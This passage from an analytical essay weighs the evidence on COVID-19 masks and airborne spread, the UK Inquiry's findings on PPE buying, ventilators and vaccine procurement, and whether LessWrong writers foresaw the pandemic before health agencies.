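Henning Bundgaard and colleagues ran the first large trial of masks against COVID-19, in Denmark in April and May 2020, when few Danes wore them. They randomly assigned about 6,000 adults to wear surgical masks outside the home for a month or to go without them. Of the 4,862 who finished, 1.8% of the mask group and 2.1% of the control group caught the virus. With so few infections, the result was compatible with anything from a 46% reduction in the wearer's risk to a 23% increase. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the risk, and fewer than half of the mask group said they had worn the masks fully as instructed. The trial could not measure whether masks protected people other than the wearer.

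In a trial published in *Science* in 2022, Jason Abaluck and colleagues tested the effect of promoting masks, rather than of masks themselves, among more than 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. In half of the villages, they gave out free masks, explained why masks mattered, enlisted local leaders and had people remind passers-by to wear them. Proper mask-wearing rose from 13% to 42%. The team tested blood from people who reported symptoms and found 9.5% fewer symptomatic infections in the villages with the programme, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Surgical masks reduced these infections by 11% overall and by 35% among people over 60. The researchers found no clear effect for cloth masks, which the CDC had recommended.

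Maria Chikina, Wesley Pegden and Benjamin Recht reanalysed the Bangladeshi data and found that the raw numbers of symptomatic infections were almost the same, 1,086 in the villages with the programme and 1,106 in the others. The rates differed mainly because staff, who knew which villages were getting masks, had enrolled more people there. If the extra people were less likely to be ill, the masks would have looked more effective than they were. The trial is still the best direct evidence on mask promotion, but it supports a small benefit at most, from a programme that got fewer than half of people to wear masks.

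A Norwegian team published another trial of individual wearers in the *BMJ* in 2024. In early 2023 they asked about half of 4,647 adults to wear surgical masks in public for two weeks. In the mask group, 8.9% reported symptoms of a respiratory infection, compared with 12.2% of the others. The difference is clear, but the participants knew which group they were in and reported their own symptoms. There were too few confirmed COVID-19 cases to show whether masks had prevented any.

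The most quoted summary of the evidence came from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research. In January 2023 Tom Jefferson and colleagues pooled trials of medical masks, most of them about influenza and from before the pandemic. Compared with no masks, the risk ratio for laboratory-confirmed influenza or COVID-19 was 1.01 (uncertainty range 0.72 to 1.42), where 1 means no difference. Jefferson said in an interview that there was no evidence that masks made any difference. Many commentators took the review to show that masks don't work. In March Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, called that reading "inaccurate and misleading". She said the review had asked whether *promoting* masks slowed the spread of viruses, and that the results were inconclusive.

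Soares-Weiser's reading fits the numbers better, since a range from 0.72 to 1.42 includes a benefit that any health agency would want. Trisha Greenhalgh and colleagues argued in a 2024 review that the pooled trials understated what masks can do, because many participants wore them only some of the time. Greenhalgh's group relied more on laboratory studies and concluded that masks work when people wear them correctly and consistently. That is probably right, but an agency advising a whole population also has to account for the people who don't wear them that way.

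Together, the trials make it likely that surgical masks give the wearer some protection and that promoting them reduces infection slightly. They don't show how large either effect is for COVID-19, whether cloth masks help, or what happens when nearly everyone wears a mask. They don't support Adams's statement that masks were ineffective for the public, or the confidence with which some governments later required them.

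### Droplets and aerosols

The agencies' mistake about airborne spread was more serious, because it affected advice on ventilation, distancing and the protection of hospital staff as well as masks. Infection-control guidance had long divided exhaled particles into large droplets, which fall within a metre or two, and aerosols, which float. It put the boundary at five microns. Distance and clean hands should give good protection against a disease that spreads by droplets, but people can inhale aerosols across a room, so fresh air and close-fitting masks matter more if it spreads that way.

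The five-micron boundary was too low. In still air, a small particle's falling speed increases with the square of its diameter. A five-micron particle takes about half an hour to fall from head height, while a 100-micron particle takes several seconds, so many particles well above five microns stay in the air long enough to be inhaled. Katherine Randall and colleagues traced the error in 2021. Research from the 1930s had put the boundary near 100 microns, but later writers confused it with the size of particle that reaches deep enough into the lungs to cause tuberculosis. *An expert report on the physical sciences underpinning Covid-19 transmission* (2024), by the bioengineer Clive Beggs, covered the dispute for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. A statement to the inquiry objected to relying on any single size, because the spread of airborne particles also depends on many environmental conditions.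 That objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to boundaries of 100 microns and five microns.

When the WHO denied airborne spread in a March 2020 post, it cited an analysis of 75,465 Chinese cases that had reported none. This was weak evidence, because investigators looking for close contacts will mostly find close contacts, and a person standing a metre from a patient can inhale aerosols as well as catch droplets. Tufekci, in *Covid a lesson for officials on fragility of trust*, adds that scientists had long understood SARS, a very similar virus, to be airborne. The day after the WHO's post, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on a choir practice in Washington State where one singer had apparently infected 52 of the 60 others in two and a half hours. The singers had also shared snacks and sat close together, so the outbreak did not prove airborne spread, but it was hard to reconcile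 with a flat denial.

The WHO could have said in March 2020 that it did not know whether COVID-19 spread through the air. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist for most of the pandemic, told *Science* in 2022 that the WHO should have acknowledged airborne spread much earlier, based on the evidence it already had.

### British hospitals and the Module 3 report

British hospital guidance followed the droplet theory for longer. Staff generally wore loose-fitting surgical masks. The guidance reserved FFP3 respirators, which seal against the face and filter out at least 99% of test particles, mainly for intensive care and "aerosol-generating procedures" such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. Barry Jones, a doctor who chaired a campaign for better protection, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) that a group of government scientific advisers had reported as early as 14 April 2020 that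 the virus probably spread by aerosol.

The Infection Prevention and Control (IPC) Cell, which wrote the guidance, heard the same from one of its participants. BBC News' *High-grade masks evidence weak, Covid inquiry told* quotes the minutes of a meeting on 22 December 2020, shortly after the more infectious Alpha variant appeared. Colin Brown of Public Health England said, "Our understanding of aerosol transmission has changed," and recommended FFP3 masks in all healthcare settings as a precaution while they waited for evidence. The Cell decided against recommending them, and the advice did not change until January 2022.

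Heather Hallett, chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published its findings on the health service on 19 March 2026. In the Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* statement, she said that "fundamental flaws" in infection-control guidance had put patients and health workers at risk. According to the Inquiry's *We coped, but only just* (2026), the main flaw was that the first guidance assumed the virus spread by contact and failed to consider how far it also spread by aerosol.

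Officials could cite the WHO's guidance. The statement to the Inquiry that questioned particle sizes called that guidance informative, because it drew on the available evidence and a virus spreads by the same routes in every country. But the statement also acknowledged that Britain was not obliged to follow the WHO. The IPC Cell could have weighed the WHO's view against other evidence, and it had much more of that evidence by December 2020.

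Hallett did not accept everything the critics said. Her report found no conclusive evidence for giving FFP3 respirators to healthcare staff, which disappointed the British Medical Association (Tonkin, 2026, *‘Almost superhuman’ staff saved NHS from Covid disaster, inquiry finds*).

Jones's group, the Covid-19 Airborne Transmission Alliance (CATA), called the demand for more research indefensible. In a statement in BOHS's *COVID-19 Inquiry Report Leaves UK Unprepared for Future Airborne Threats, Experts Warn*, it pointed out that the health service already uses FFP3 masks against other airborne diseases, and that nobody had shown a loose surgical mask to be as protective. The trial evidence is less favourable to CATA. Mark Loeb and colleagues randomly assigned 1,009 health workers in four countries to surgical masks or to N95 respirators, which meet a slightly less stringent standard than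 FFP3. COVID-19 infected 10.5% of the surgical mask group and 9.3% of the respirator group, but the trial was too small to rule out either a substantial benefit from respirators or no benefit. Staff also caught the virus at home and in canteens, where neither mask helped them.

The Inquiry's two findings are consistent, because an agency can be wrong about how a virus spreads while the evidence for one remedy remains weak. CATA sometimes overlooked this distinction. CATA (2026) told its members that the Inquiry had confirmed the airborne route as dominant, but the Inquiry's summaries say only that the virus "also" spread that way.

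For the next pandemic, Hallett (2026) recommended a new guidance body that includes experts in viral transmission as well as clinicians. It should guard against each plausible route until there is enough evidence to rule it out, and explain the reasons for its advice. She also asked the four nations to stop judging risk only by a list of procedures. In April 2026 CATA complained that the national manuals still did so. The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 3 report* (2026), published on 14 September, covers all ten of her recommendations and the government's further plans. Revised manuals would be better evidence of reform than the response.

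### Whether new knowledge explains the reversals

Tufekci, a sociologist who began reporting on the pandemic in February 2020, thinks officials misled the public and lost its trust as a result. In March, startled by official claims that masks were harmful, she urged the authorities to be honest about the possible benefits instead of shaping their message to prevent panic over a shortage. She kept finding in her later reporting that senior officials were afraid to tell the truth, or to admit ignorance, in case they frightened people. In her view, the denial of airborne spread led authorities to close beaches and parks, delayed the opening of schools, and wasted money on plastic screens that would have been better spent on air filters. It also gave people less reason to believe later statements about vaccines.

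Blumenthal and Morone (2026), in *How COVID turned America against science*, defend the officials. Researchers first assumed that the new virus behaved like influenza, so it made sense to recommend masks only for the sick. Masks for everyone made sense once researchers discovered that people without symptoms could spread the virus. On this account Fauci "wasn't being evasive", though Blumenthal and Morone blame scientists for never explaining why their guidance kept changing.

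New evidence did contribute to the CDC's decision on masks. In late March it reported that 13 of 23 infected residents in a nursing home near Seattle had no symptoms when they were tested, and that ten of those 13 became ill within a week. On 1 April it published evidence from Singapore that people had infected others before they felt ill. It recommended cloth masks two days later.

But there had been earlier warnings. On 31 January Fauci himself said that a report from Germany left no doubt that people without symptoms were passing on the virus. The report turned out to be weak evidence, because the woman at its centre had felt mildly unwell. But by 20 February, 634 people on the cruise ship *Diamond Princess* had tested positive, and 328 of them had no symptoms when tested. The comparison with influenza doesn't fully excuse the officials either. In 2019 the WHO had conditionally recommended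 masks for people without symptoms in a severe influenza pandemic. It admitted having no evidence that this worked, but thought it plausible enough to try. In early 2020 it still lacked evidence, yet gave the opposite advice.

It is harder to tell how much the reversals reduced trust. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023. Most of the fall was among Republicans, although Democrats had heard the same advice. Blumenthal and Morone describe how President Trump turned against the health agencies in the spring of 2020. Tufekci's own comparison with Britain also complicates her case. In 2021 she found Londoners taking whatever vaccine the health service offered, because it had earned their trust over decades. British officials had also advised the public against masks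 and then reversed themselves, so a reversal does not always destroy trust.

Officials were right, on the evidence of the time, to ask the public to leave medical masks for hospitals, and the CDC's reversal in April was a reasonable response to new findings, if a few weeks late. The WHO's further delay until June is harder to justify, though the trials suggest that earlier advice on cloth masks might have prevented few infections. Officials were clearly wrong to call masks ineffective when the evidence was merely thin, and to deny airborne spread when nobody had ruled it out. In both cases they treated a lack of evidence for something as evidence against it. The IPC Cell's refusal to upgrade masks in December 2020 was less clearly wrong, because respirators were unproven, but by then it had no good reason to keep basing its guidance on droplets.

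Someone who didn't believe Adams in February 2020 could still have had good reason to do as he asked, because hospitals needed the masks whether or not masks also protected the general public.

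## Assessing the record: protective equipment, ventilators and vaccines

Hospitals needed those masks because governments had stored too few, and making up the shortage led to some of the most wasteful spending of the pandemic. *Module 5 Report* (Hallett, 2026) found that Britain's four governments spent about £14.9 billion on personal protective equipment (PPE), such as masks, gloves, aprons and gowns, between January 2020 and June 2022, and wasted almost £10 billion of it. During the same period, the British and American governments ordered vaccines that nobody had yet shown to work, and those orders became the main success of both countries' pandemic response.

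### A stockpile for the wrong disease

British officials had planned for their PPE stockpile to last 15 weeks, the expected length of one influenza wave. It would supply only hospitals treating patients with symptoms, while care homes and family doctors would have to buy their own. The first wave of COVID-19 lasted about six months, and people without symptoms spread the virus, so far more staff needed protection for far longer.

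The stockpile also fell short of its targets. In October 2019 England had less than a quarter of the aprons and gloves it was supposed to have. In January 2020 it had 3.8 million masks, but officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. In June 2019 an advisory group had recommended buying 20 million gowns. The board that oversaw purchases first discussed this in October, and buying did not start until February 2020.

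To refill the stockpile, officials relied on "just-in-time" contracts, under which suppliers promised to deliver PPE shortly before hospitals needed it. This cost less than storing more. Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, which the health department owned, activated the contracts on 31 January 2020. The suppliers could not deliver, because every country wanted the same goods and many of those goods came from China. The company had no backup plan, and nobody had tested the existing plans in an exercise. Hallett's criticism does not depend on hindsight, because planners could have predicted that a pandemic would raise demand for masks everywhere at once and that suppliers would struggle to deliver.

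Officials had told Matt Hancock, the health secretary, that Britain's pandemic preparations led the world. He learned how bad the stockpile was only when he asked for details in February 2020. Officials had counted the aprons and gloves four months earlier, and that count was much stronger evidence than a general assurance from the people responsible for the preparations.

The United States had a similar problem. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2022 that the Strategic National Stockpile contained most of the types of medical supplies that official reviews had recommended, but often too few of each. Officials blamed limited budgets.

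### Where the money went

When the British health department set up a central buying team in March 2020, the team could not see how much PPE hospitals held or how fast they were using it. At first buyers assumed that hospitals had none. Until May they relied on forecasts based on guesses about how fast the virus would spread, how well lockdowns would work and how often staff would see patients. The modellers set high targets to be safe. A Cabinet Office presentation later called this "projection guessing".

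Prices rose quickly while the team was buying. Javid (2022), who succeeded Hancock, told Parliament in *DHSC Update* that the average price of one common type of glove had risen more than sixfold. He also said that buyers had allowed for some suppliers failing to deliver, and that more orders had succeeded than they had predicted.

Some overbuying was sensible, so leftover stock doesn't prove that anyone bought carelessly. Suppose being one gown short does harm *s* and having one gown too many does harm *w*. A buyer who wants to minimize expected harm should order enough to meet demand with probability *s*/(*s* + *w*). If a missing gown is 19 times as bad as a spare one, that probability is 95%, and the buyer will nearly always have gowns left over.

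Better information would still have reduced the cost of guarding against a shortage. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that demand is equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150 million gowns. To have a 95% chance of meeting it, a buyer should order 145 million and can expect about 45 million to go unused. If good records narrow the range to between 90 and 110 million, an order of 109 million gives the same protection and leaves only about 9 million unused. A purchase can therefore be right at the time and still involve a great deal of waste that earlier planning would have prevented.

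The health department's accounts show roughly how much waste there was of each kind. ITV News (2022) quoted a breakdown of the £8.7 billion that the department had lost on PPE by March 2021. More than half, £4.7 billion, came from market prices falling after the department bought the equipment. Another £2.6 billion was for items that did not suit health or social care but might be useful elsewhere. Surplus stock accounted for £0.75 billion, and defective or unusable items for £0.67 billion.

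The surplus was mostly a reasonable bet. Buyers in April 2020 could not have avoided the high prices, but a fuller stockpile would have let them wait for the market to settle. The £2.6 billion of unsuitable items looks more avoidable, because Hallett found that buyers had no adequate guide to what to buy. Some defective goods were probably inevitable, since officials generally could not inspect PPE until it reached Britain. Fraud accounts for little of the total. The department estimated that it had lost £256 million to PPE fraud and had recovered about £63 million by December 2024.

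The write-off had reached £9.9 billion by the 2022–23 accounts. The National Audit Office's *Department of Health and Social Care accounts 2022-23* puts the department's PPE spending at £13.6 billion. The write-off includes falls in market price as well as unusable equipment, according to Civil Service World's *DHSC writes off almost 10bn of PPE*, so Hallett's description of it as £9.9 billion of "unused PPE" is too simple. In 2022 the department still expected to use much of the stock that had lost value, but it later decided to dispose of nearly all its remaining PPE, so a large part did go unused.

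Hallett said in her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report* that risking public money to buy quickly "was the right choice", but her main criticism was that poor planning had made the choice so stark. She recommended digital stock records across Britain within three years. Northern Ireland's experience suggests that records alone will not be enough. It already had an electronic system that tracked supplies on hospital wards, but the system assumed slower deliveries than the emergency required, so officials replaced it with forecasts. In 2023 auditors there still found about £43 million of PPE at risk of expiring before use.

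### The High Priority Lane

In the spring of 2020 more than 15,000 suppliers offered to sell PPE to the British government. Many people with connections skipped the online form and wrote to ministers, members of parliament or senior officials, who then pressed the buying team for updates. Emily Lawson of NHS England decided to send the most promising of these offers to a separate mailbox. The team that handled them from March to May became known as the High Priority Lane or VIP Lane.

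Offers in the lane faced an easier first check. Each had a caseworker, and suppliers usually got an answer sooner, which mattered because buyers generally disregarded offers more than two weeks old. Suppliers in the lane then went through the same financial and technical checks as everyone else. Of the 430 suppliers in the lane, 54 (13%) won contracts, compared with 160 (1%) of the other 15,194.

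Officials who had worked in the lane told the Inquiry that its offers were simply better, but the department's data do not support this. Only 11% of the lane's contracts were with manufacturers, compared with 28% of the others, and the lane paid higher average prices for each type of PPE. The department found quality problems in 18% of the lane's contracts (21 of 117) and 7% of the others (19 of 257). Some of the data are missing, and the lane operated only in the most frantic months, which could account for some of the difference.

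Hallett found no evidence of cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final decisions to award or reject contracts. But she found that the lane favoured suppliers with connections to the government. Of the 36 people who referred successful offers, 15 had links to the governing Conservative Party. The High Court had already ruled in 2022 that the lane was unlawful because it did not treat offers equally. The evidence on one supplier, PPE Medpro, is not yet public. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026) explains that the Inquiry is withholding its chapter on the company to protect a criminal investigation.

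The lane is also an example of misplaced epistemic deference. Officials treated a referrer's standing as evidence that the supplier could deliver, but nearly two-thirds of referrers had made no checks on the supplier. In April 2020 Max Cairnduff, who led the team, suggested giving some extra weight to an offer from a VIP when two offers were otherwise equal. The technical checkers refused. Cairnduff told the Inquiry that he had been wrong and had been "buried in an ocean of cases".

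### Ventilators

Britain also expected to run short of ventilators, the machines that breathe for the most seriously ill patients, and had no large manufacturer of intensive care ventilators. On 13 March 2020 the government launched the Ventilator Challenge and asked industry to make 30,000 in eight weeks. Ramani Moonesinghe, a senior NHS doctor, wrote the first specification with her husband, an engineer, in one working day. The government then paired small ventilator companies with larger manufacturers. One group, which included Ford, McLaren and Airbus, had a production contract within 13 days.

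By July the NHS had received more than 15,000 ventilators, which would normally have taken about four and a half years to produce. That was half the original target and three months late, but it was enough because hospitals needed fewer than forecast. The government wrote off £143.1 million on designs and parts it did not use. Hallett counted this money as waste, but she thought the Treasury's light oversight had helped the project move quickly and adapt. In her report, she praised the cooperation with industry as a model for future pandemics. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) also praises British embassies for finding suppliers abroad.

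Buying finished ventilators from abroad went less well. Moonesinghe's team usually had to judge them from marketing material. One Chinese model, designed mainly for moving patients, arrived in late March. An intensive care doctor warned that using it could cause "significant patient harm, including death", and the department withdrew it on 19 April. By contrast, the government had brought in doctors, the medical regulator and an independent tester to assess each British design. These assessments took little time compared with the delay a useless machine would have caused.

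### Buying vaccines before the results

Developing a vaccine usually takes 10 to 20 years, partly because companies avoid paying for a stage until the previous one has succeeded. They test a vaccine on a few people, then hundreds, then thousands, before spending heavily on mass production. In 2020 governments paid companies to make doses while the large trials were still running. If a vaccine failed, the government would lose its money, but nobody outside the trials would have received the vaccine.

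The United States launched Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, aiming for 300 million vaccine doses, with the first ready by January 2021. It backed six vaccines that used three technologies. Between May and August it agreed to pay AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion, Novavax $1.6 billion, and Sanofi and GSK up to $2.1 billion. It ordered 100 million doses each from Moderna, for $1.5 billion, and Johnson & Johnson, for about $1 billion. Pfizer paid for its own development and would receive $1.95 billion for its first 100 million doses only if the FDA authorized the vaccine. Warp Speed therefore deserves less credit for Pfizer's vaccine than for Moderna's, although a guaranteed buyer still helped.

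The FDA authorized the Pfizer vaccine on 11 December 2020 and the Moderna vaccine a week later. In a February 2021 audit, the Government Accountability Office reported that companies had combined or overlapped trial phases and started large-scale manufacturing early. It also found that Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses by the end of January, about a third of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March. Vaccination was slow at first. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but only about 3 million had received a dose by then.

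Several American investments in vaccines failed or produced results late. The FDA never authorized the AstraZeneca or Sanofi vaccines, and it did not authorize Novavax's until July 2022. A contractor contaminated Johnson & Johnson doses with material from the AstraZeneca vaccine at its Baltimore factory, and congressional investigators later reported that the company's failures had led to the loss of nearly 400 million doses.

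Britain set up its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 under Kate Bingham, a biotechnology investor. The taskforce looked for vaccines that could enter trials that year, win quick approval and go into mass production, preferably in Britain. It gave Pfizer priority over Moderna because Moderna would probably deliver up to four months later. By the end of the year it had arranged access to 357 million doses of seven vaccines, including 100 million from Oxford and AstraZeneca. In December 2020 the National Audit Office reported that the government had agreed to pay £914 million in advance that it would not get back if the vaccines failed.

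Buying so many vaccines raised the chance that at least one would work. If each vaccine has a 30% chance of working and the chances are independent, a government that buys one will probably end up with nothing. If it buys seven, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁷, or about 92%. The real chances were not independent, because nearly all the vaccines trained the immune system to recognize the same viral protein. Choosing different technologies reduced this dependence but couldn't remove it.

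Britain gave its first vaccine dose outside a trial on 8 December 2020. Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* reports about 132 million vaccinations during 2021, and almost 87% of adults in England had received at least one dose by July. Hallett called the programme one of the success stories of the pandemic. She also found that uptake was lower in poorer areas and some ethnic minority communities, partly because people there distrusted the authorities. Vaccines harmed a small minority of people, and she found that the payment scheme for them gave too little support.

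Poorer countries waited much longer for vaccines. COVAX, an international programme for sharing them, aimed to make 2 billion doses available by the end of 2021. By September 2022 it had delivered just over 1.7 billion, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce*. Britain gave COVAX £548 million but bought very few doses through it, because its own deals had gone well.

### How many deaths the vaccines prevented

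In *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022) modelled how the virus spread in 185 countries and territories, then ran the model again without vaccines. Using reported COVID-19 deaths to fit the model, they estimated that vaccines had prevented 14.4 million deaths in one year. Because many countries undercounted COVID-19 deaths, they also fitted the model to excess deaths, which are deaths from any cause above the usual number, and estimated that vaccines had prevented 19.8 million.

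*Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025) covered almost four years but estimated that vaccines saved only 2.5 million lives, with a range from 1.4 to 4 million. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this is one death prevented for every 5,400 doses. Of the people saved, 90% were 60 or older.

In outline, Ioannidis and colleagues multiplied the number of vaccinated people in each age group by the share who would catch the virus, the share of infections that kill, and the share of those deaths that a vaccine prevents. They did not simulate an epidemic. Their result is very sensitive to these shares. Halving all three reduces it to an eighth, and 2.5 million is about an eighth of 19.8 million.

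This method leaves out the people whom vaccines protected by slowing the spread of the virus. But Watson and colleagues attributed only 4.3 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to this indirect protection, so most of the gap must come from how many unvaccinated people each team expected to catch the virus and die. Ioannidis and colleagues assumed that infection was less deadly. They also criticized earlier studies for relying on strong assumptions, and one assumption in the Watson model does look doubtful. The model did not allow for people and governments becoming more cautious as deaths rose, so it probably exaggerates how many people would have died in 2021 without vaccines.

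Hallett quoted a separate estimate that vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. If the worldwide total were 2.5 million, England would account for 18% of it with less than 1% of the world's people, so the two figures can hardly both be right. The true worldwide number is uncertain by millions, but even the lowest estimate, 1.4 million lives saved, is a very large benefit.

### Why the vaccine programmes did better

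Britain bought PPE at risk too, so a willingness to take risks does not explain the difference. Vaccine buying also produced waste. The National Audit Office's *DHSC annual report and accounts 2021-22* records a £3.5 billion write-down on PPE, vaccines and medicines that the department had ordered but no longer expected to use. If the vaccines had all failed, their buyers would probably have faced the same criticism as the PPE team. People judge a gamble partly by its outcome, so they overrate the judgement of successful buyers and underrate that of unsuccessful ones.

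Hallett gives much of the credit for the vaccines to earlier preparation. Scientists had been working on the underlying technologies for decades, and the Oxford group had already used its own technology to develop a vaccine against MERS. The PPE stockpile, by comparison, was out of date. The evidence supports this explanation well for vaccines, but the Ventilator Challenge delivered with almost no preparation. It faced an easier test, though, because demand for ventilators fell before a shortfall could matter.

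Expertise probably helped as well. Clive Dix, who chose the Taskforce's vaccines, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he got the job after offering Bingham his help. They had known each other for over 15 years, and she had backed him to lead two biotech companies. So the Taskforce used personal connections, as the High Priority Lane did. But Bingham knew Dix's work in the field where she needed help, while most of the people who referred PPE suppliers had checked nothing. Dix also had an easier choice than the PPE buyers, who were sorting through thousands of offers for goods they could not inspect. He was comparing a limited number of vaccines, all of which would go through large trials.

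The campaign group Clinically Vulnerable Families pointed to political priority. Its lawyer told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that treatments had been the "poor relation" of vaccines, which had more independence and money. Yet Britain also ran the RECOVERY trial, which found that dexamethasone, a cheap existing drug, saved lives among hospital patients. Hallett cites an estimate that the drug had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide by March 2021. Political priority may have helped the vaccines, but a programme with less political priority could still do very well.

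Having alternatives is the best supported of these explanations because it also fits the American record. In February 2020 the United States depended on a single authorized test, and most laboratories could do little when it failed. A few months later it backed six vaccines and could still have succeeded if several had failed. Britain's PPE plan, like the American testing plan, had no fallback if its one set of contracts failed. The programmes are too few and too different to show how much alternatives contributed compared with expertise or luck. But alternatives are the one advantage that does not require officials to know in advance which product will work.

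## Checking whether the critics did better

An institution's failure is a reason to rely on one's own judgement or another source instead only if that alternative does better on the same questions. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, a careful amateur answers 60% correctly, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the agency is right about 86% of the time. If the agency's accuracy turns out to be only 70%, that figure falls to about 61%. The amateur should then trust the agency less but still side with it.

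Many alignment researchers belonged to the community around LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays on how to reason well. Its members often call themselves rationalists, and many of them believe they saw the pandemic coming before the authorities did. If they are right, they would have some reason to defer less, perhaps about AI as well.

### Whether LessWrong saw the pandemic early

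In December 2025 a critic on the EA Forum called this belief a myth and compared the dates of LessWrong's posts with those of other warnings. The critic found little alarm on LessWrong before the second half of February 2020, although the *New York Times* had reported on 2 February that experts thought a pandemic increasingly likely. On 25 February the CDC warned Americans that disruption to everyday life might be severe, and San Francisco declared a state of emergency. The next day Canada's health minister advised people to store food and medicine. *Seeing the Smoke* (Falkovich, 2020), LessWrong's best-known warning, urged readers to prepare. It appeared there on 28 February, a day after Falkovich posted it on his own blog. By then American share prices had been falling for more than a week.

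The critic also cited a poll from 24–26 January in which 37% of Americans said they were very concerned about the virus spreading in the United States. Nobody polled LessWrong's users, so we can't compare the two groups directly. The poll is also weak evidence of foresight, because people can tell a pollster they are worried without doing anything about it, and many respondents were worried about Ebola and Zika too.

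Defenders replied that the critic had looked in too few places. On 26 January, Matthew Barnett posted *Concerning the Recent 2019-Novel Coronavirus Outbreak* on the EA Forum. He put the chance that the virus would kill over 50 million people within a year at more than 2%. Confirmed cases in China were doubling roughly every two days. Researchers at Imperial College London had estimated that each infected person infected 2.6 others, so control measures would have to block more than about 62% of transmission (1 − 1/2.6). A week later, the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a podcast episode on the virus.

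Barnett reviewed his post almost two years later. He was proud of the warning and of having expected a vaccine in about a year, though some authorities later thought it would take much longer. But he had overestimated how deadly the virus was, and he thought his one numerical prediction was badly specified.

Not all of his readers shared his alarm. One offered to bet at even odds that confirmed deaths would not exceed 10,000 by the end of 2020. In early February this reader changed position and gave a 60% chance that deaths would exceed 10,000, partly because the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had risen from about 3,500 deaths to just over 10,000. The confirmed total for the year was about 1.8 million.

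The people who gave early warnings also relied heavily on institutions. Barnett's argument used the Imperial estimate, and the reading list for 80,000 Hours' *What we do and don't know about the 2019-nCoV coronavirus* included WHO reports and updates from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Richard Bruns, who worked at the center, wrote in a comment on *EA should wargame Coronavirus* that its staff had been working on the outbreak almost full-time for a month. Much of their funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to the effective altruism movement, so some of the "outsiders" were funding the work of established experts.

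Other defenders made the narrower claim that rationalists were unusually willing to act on a small chance of disaster. Their favourite example is Wei Dai, who made a 700% profit by betting that the virus would hurt the stock market. The critic answered that people tell others about the trades that succeed. A trade that Falkovich suggested in December 2020 supports the critic, because it lost all the money.

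One reader in Massachusetts recalled knowing, weeks before friends and colleagues did, that daily life was about to change. Another went through the *New York Times*'s coverage for February and judged that Falkovich's essay was roughly in line with it, but more useful because Falkovich told people what to do. Some members were alarmed in January, and the forum probably helped its readers prepare sooner than their neighbours. But as a group, its members did not see the danger before the experts whose work they were reading.

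### Cummings and the bloggers

The best evidence for the bloggers comes from Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to British prime minister Boris Johnson in early 2020. UnHerd quoted a tweet in which he wrote that Falkovich's essay and a post on the blog Slate Star Codex "helped me and some others in no10 realise we were going terribly wrong". *Monastery and Throne*, by Falkovich and Speyer, dates the tweet to 20 March 2021 and identifies the post as one by Scott Alexander from 2 March 2020.

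Falkovich took his title from a 1968 experiment in which researchers pumped smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Three-quarters of the students who were alone went to investigate. When two actors in the room ignored the smoke, 90% of the students ignored it too. Falkovich argued that people were staying calm about the virus for the same reason, to avoid looking foolish, and he offered to be the first to stand up. His essay was more about social pressure than epidemiology, which may be why it helped someone whose official advisers already had the data.

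It is hard to say how much difference the essay made. The British government's plan of 3 March still said that widespread exposure might be inevitable. By 12 March its scientific advisers were warning of 500,000 deaths if nobody tried to slow the virus, and two days later 229 scientists publicly called for stricter measures. The national lockdown began on 23 March. Cummings told Parliament that several scientists had also advised him, including the mathematician Tim Gowers and DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. He also happened to read rationalist blogs, so others who gave the same warning could not have received the same credit.

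In *Changing British Minds*, Falkovich (2021) was unsure whether he deserved the credit or whether the lockdown had been right. He also admitted that he had spent much of March 2020 reading about hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that turned out not to help COVID patients. In December, by his own account, he was right that new variants would matter but underrated the vaccines. His first essay became famous because it succeeded, so his later work is a fairer sample of how well he judged the pandemic.

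### The charges against the CDC

On 7 March 2020 two LessWrong writers, Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Jim Babcock, published *Credibility of the CDC on SARS-CoV-2*, a list of eight complaints. Several were about testing: the CDC had sent out faulty kits, had tested almost nobody without a link to China or a known case while reporting no spread within American communities, and had stopped publishing the number of tests. Van Nostrand and Babcock also blamed federal rules for keeping other laboratories from testing, but noted that these rules came from the health department and the FDA.

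The remaining complaints were about what the CDC told the public. It had said that packages from China carried very little risk, that people released from quarantine posed none, and that Americans of Asian descent were no more likely than others to catch the virus. Van Nostrand and Babcock objected that Chinese Americans were more likely to have travelled to China or met someone who had, though they thought the CDC was trying to prevent attacks on Chinese Americans. They disputed the claim about quarantine by citing a paper that estimated the incubation period in three ways. Two of those estimates implied that at least one infected person in 100 would develop symptoms after the CDC's 14 days. The last complaint was that the CDC had advised healthy people against masks, probably to save them for hospitals.

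The two writers thought the CDC erred mostly by calling things safe or unnecessary. They therefore thought readers should follow its positive advice, such as washing their hands, but should not treat its reassurances as final. This rule is more careful than general distrust because how much readers defer depends on the kind of statement.

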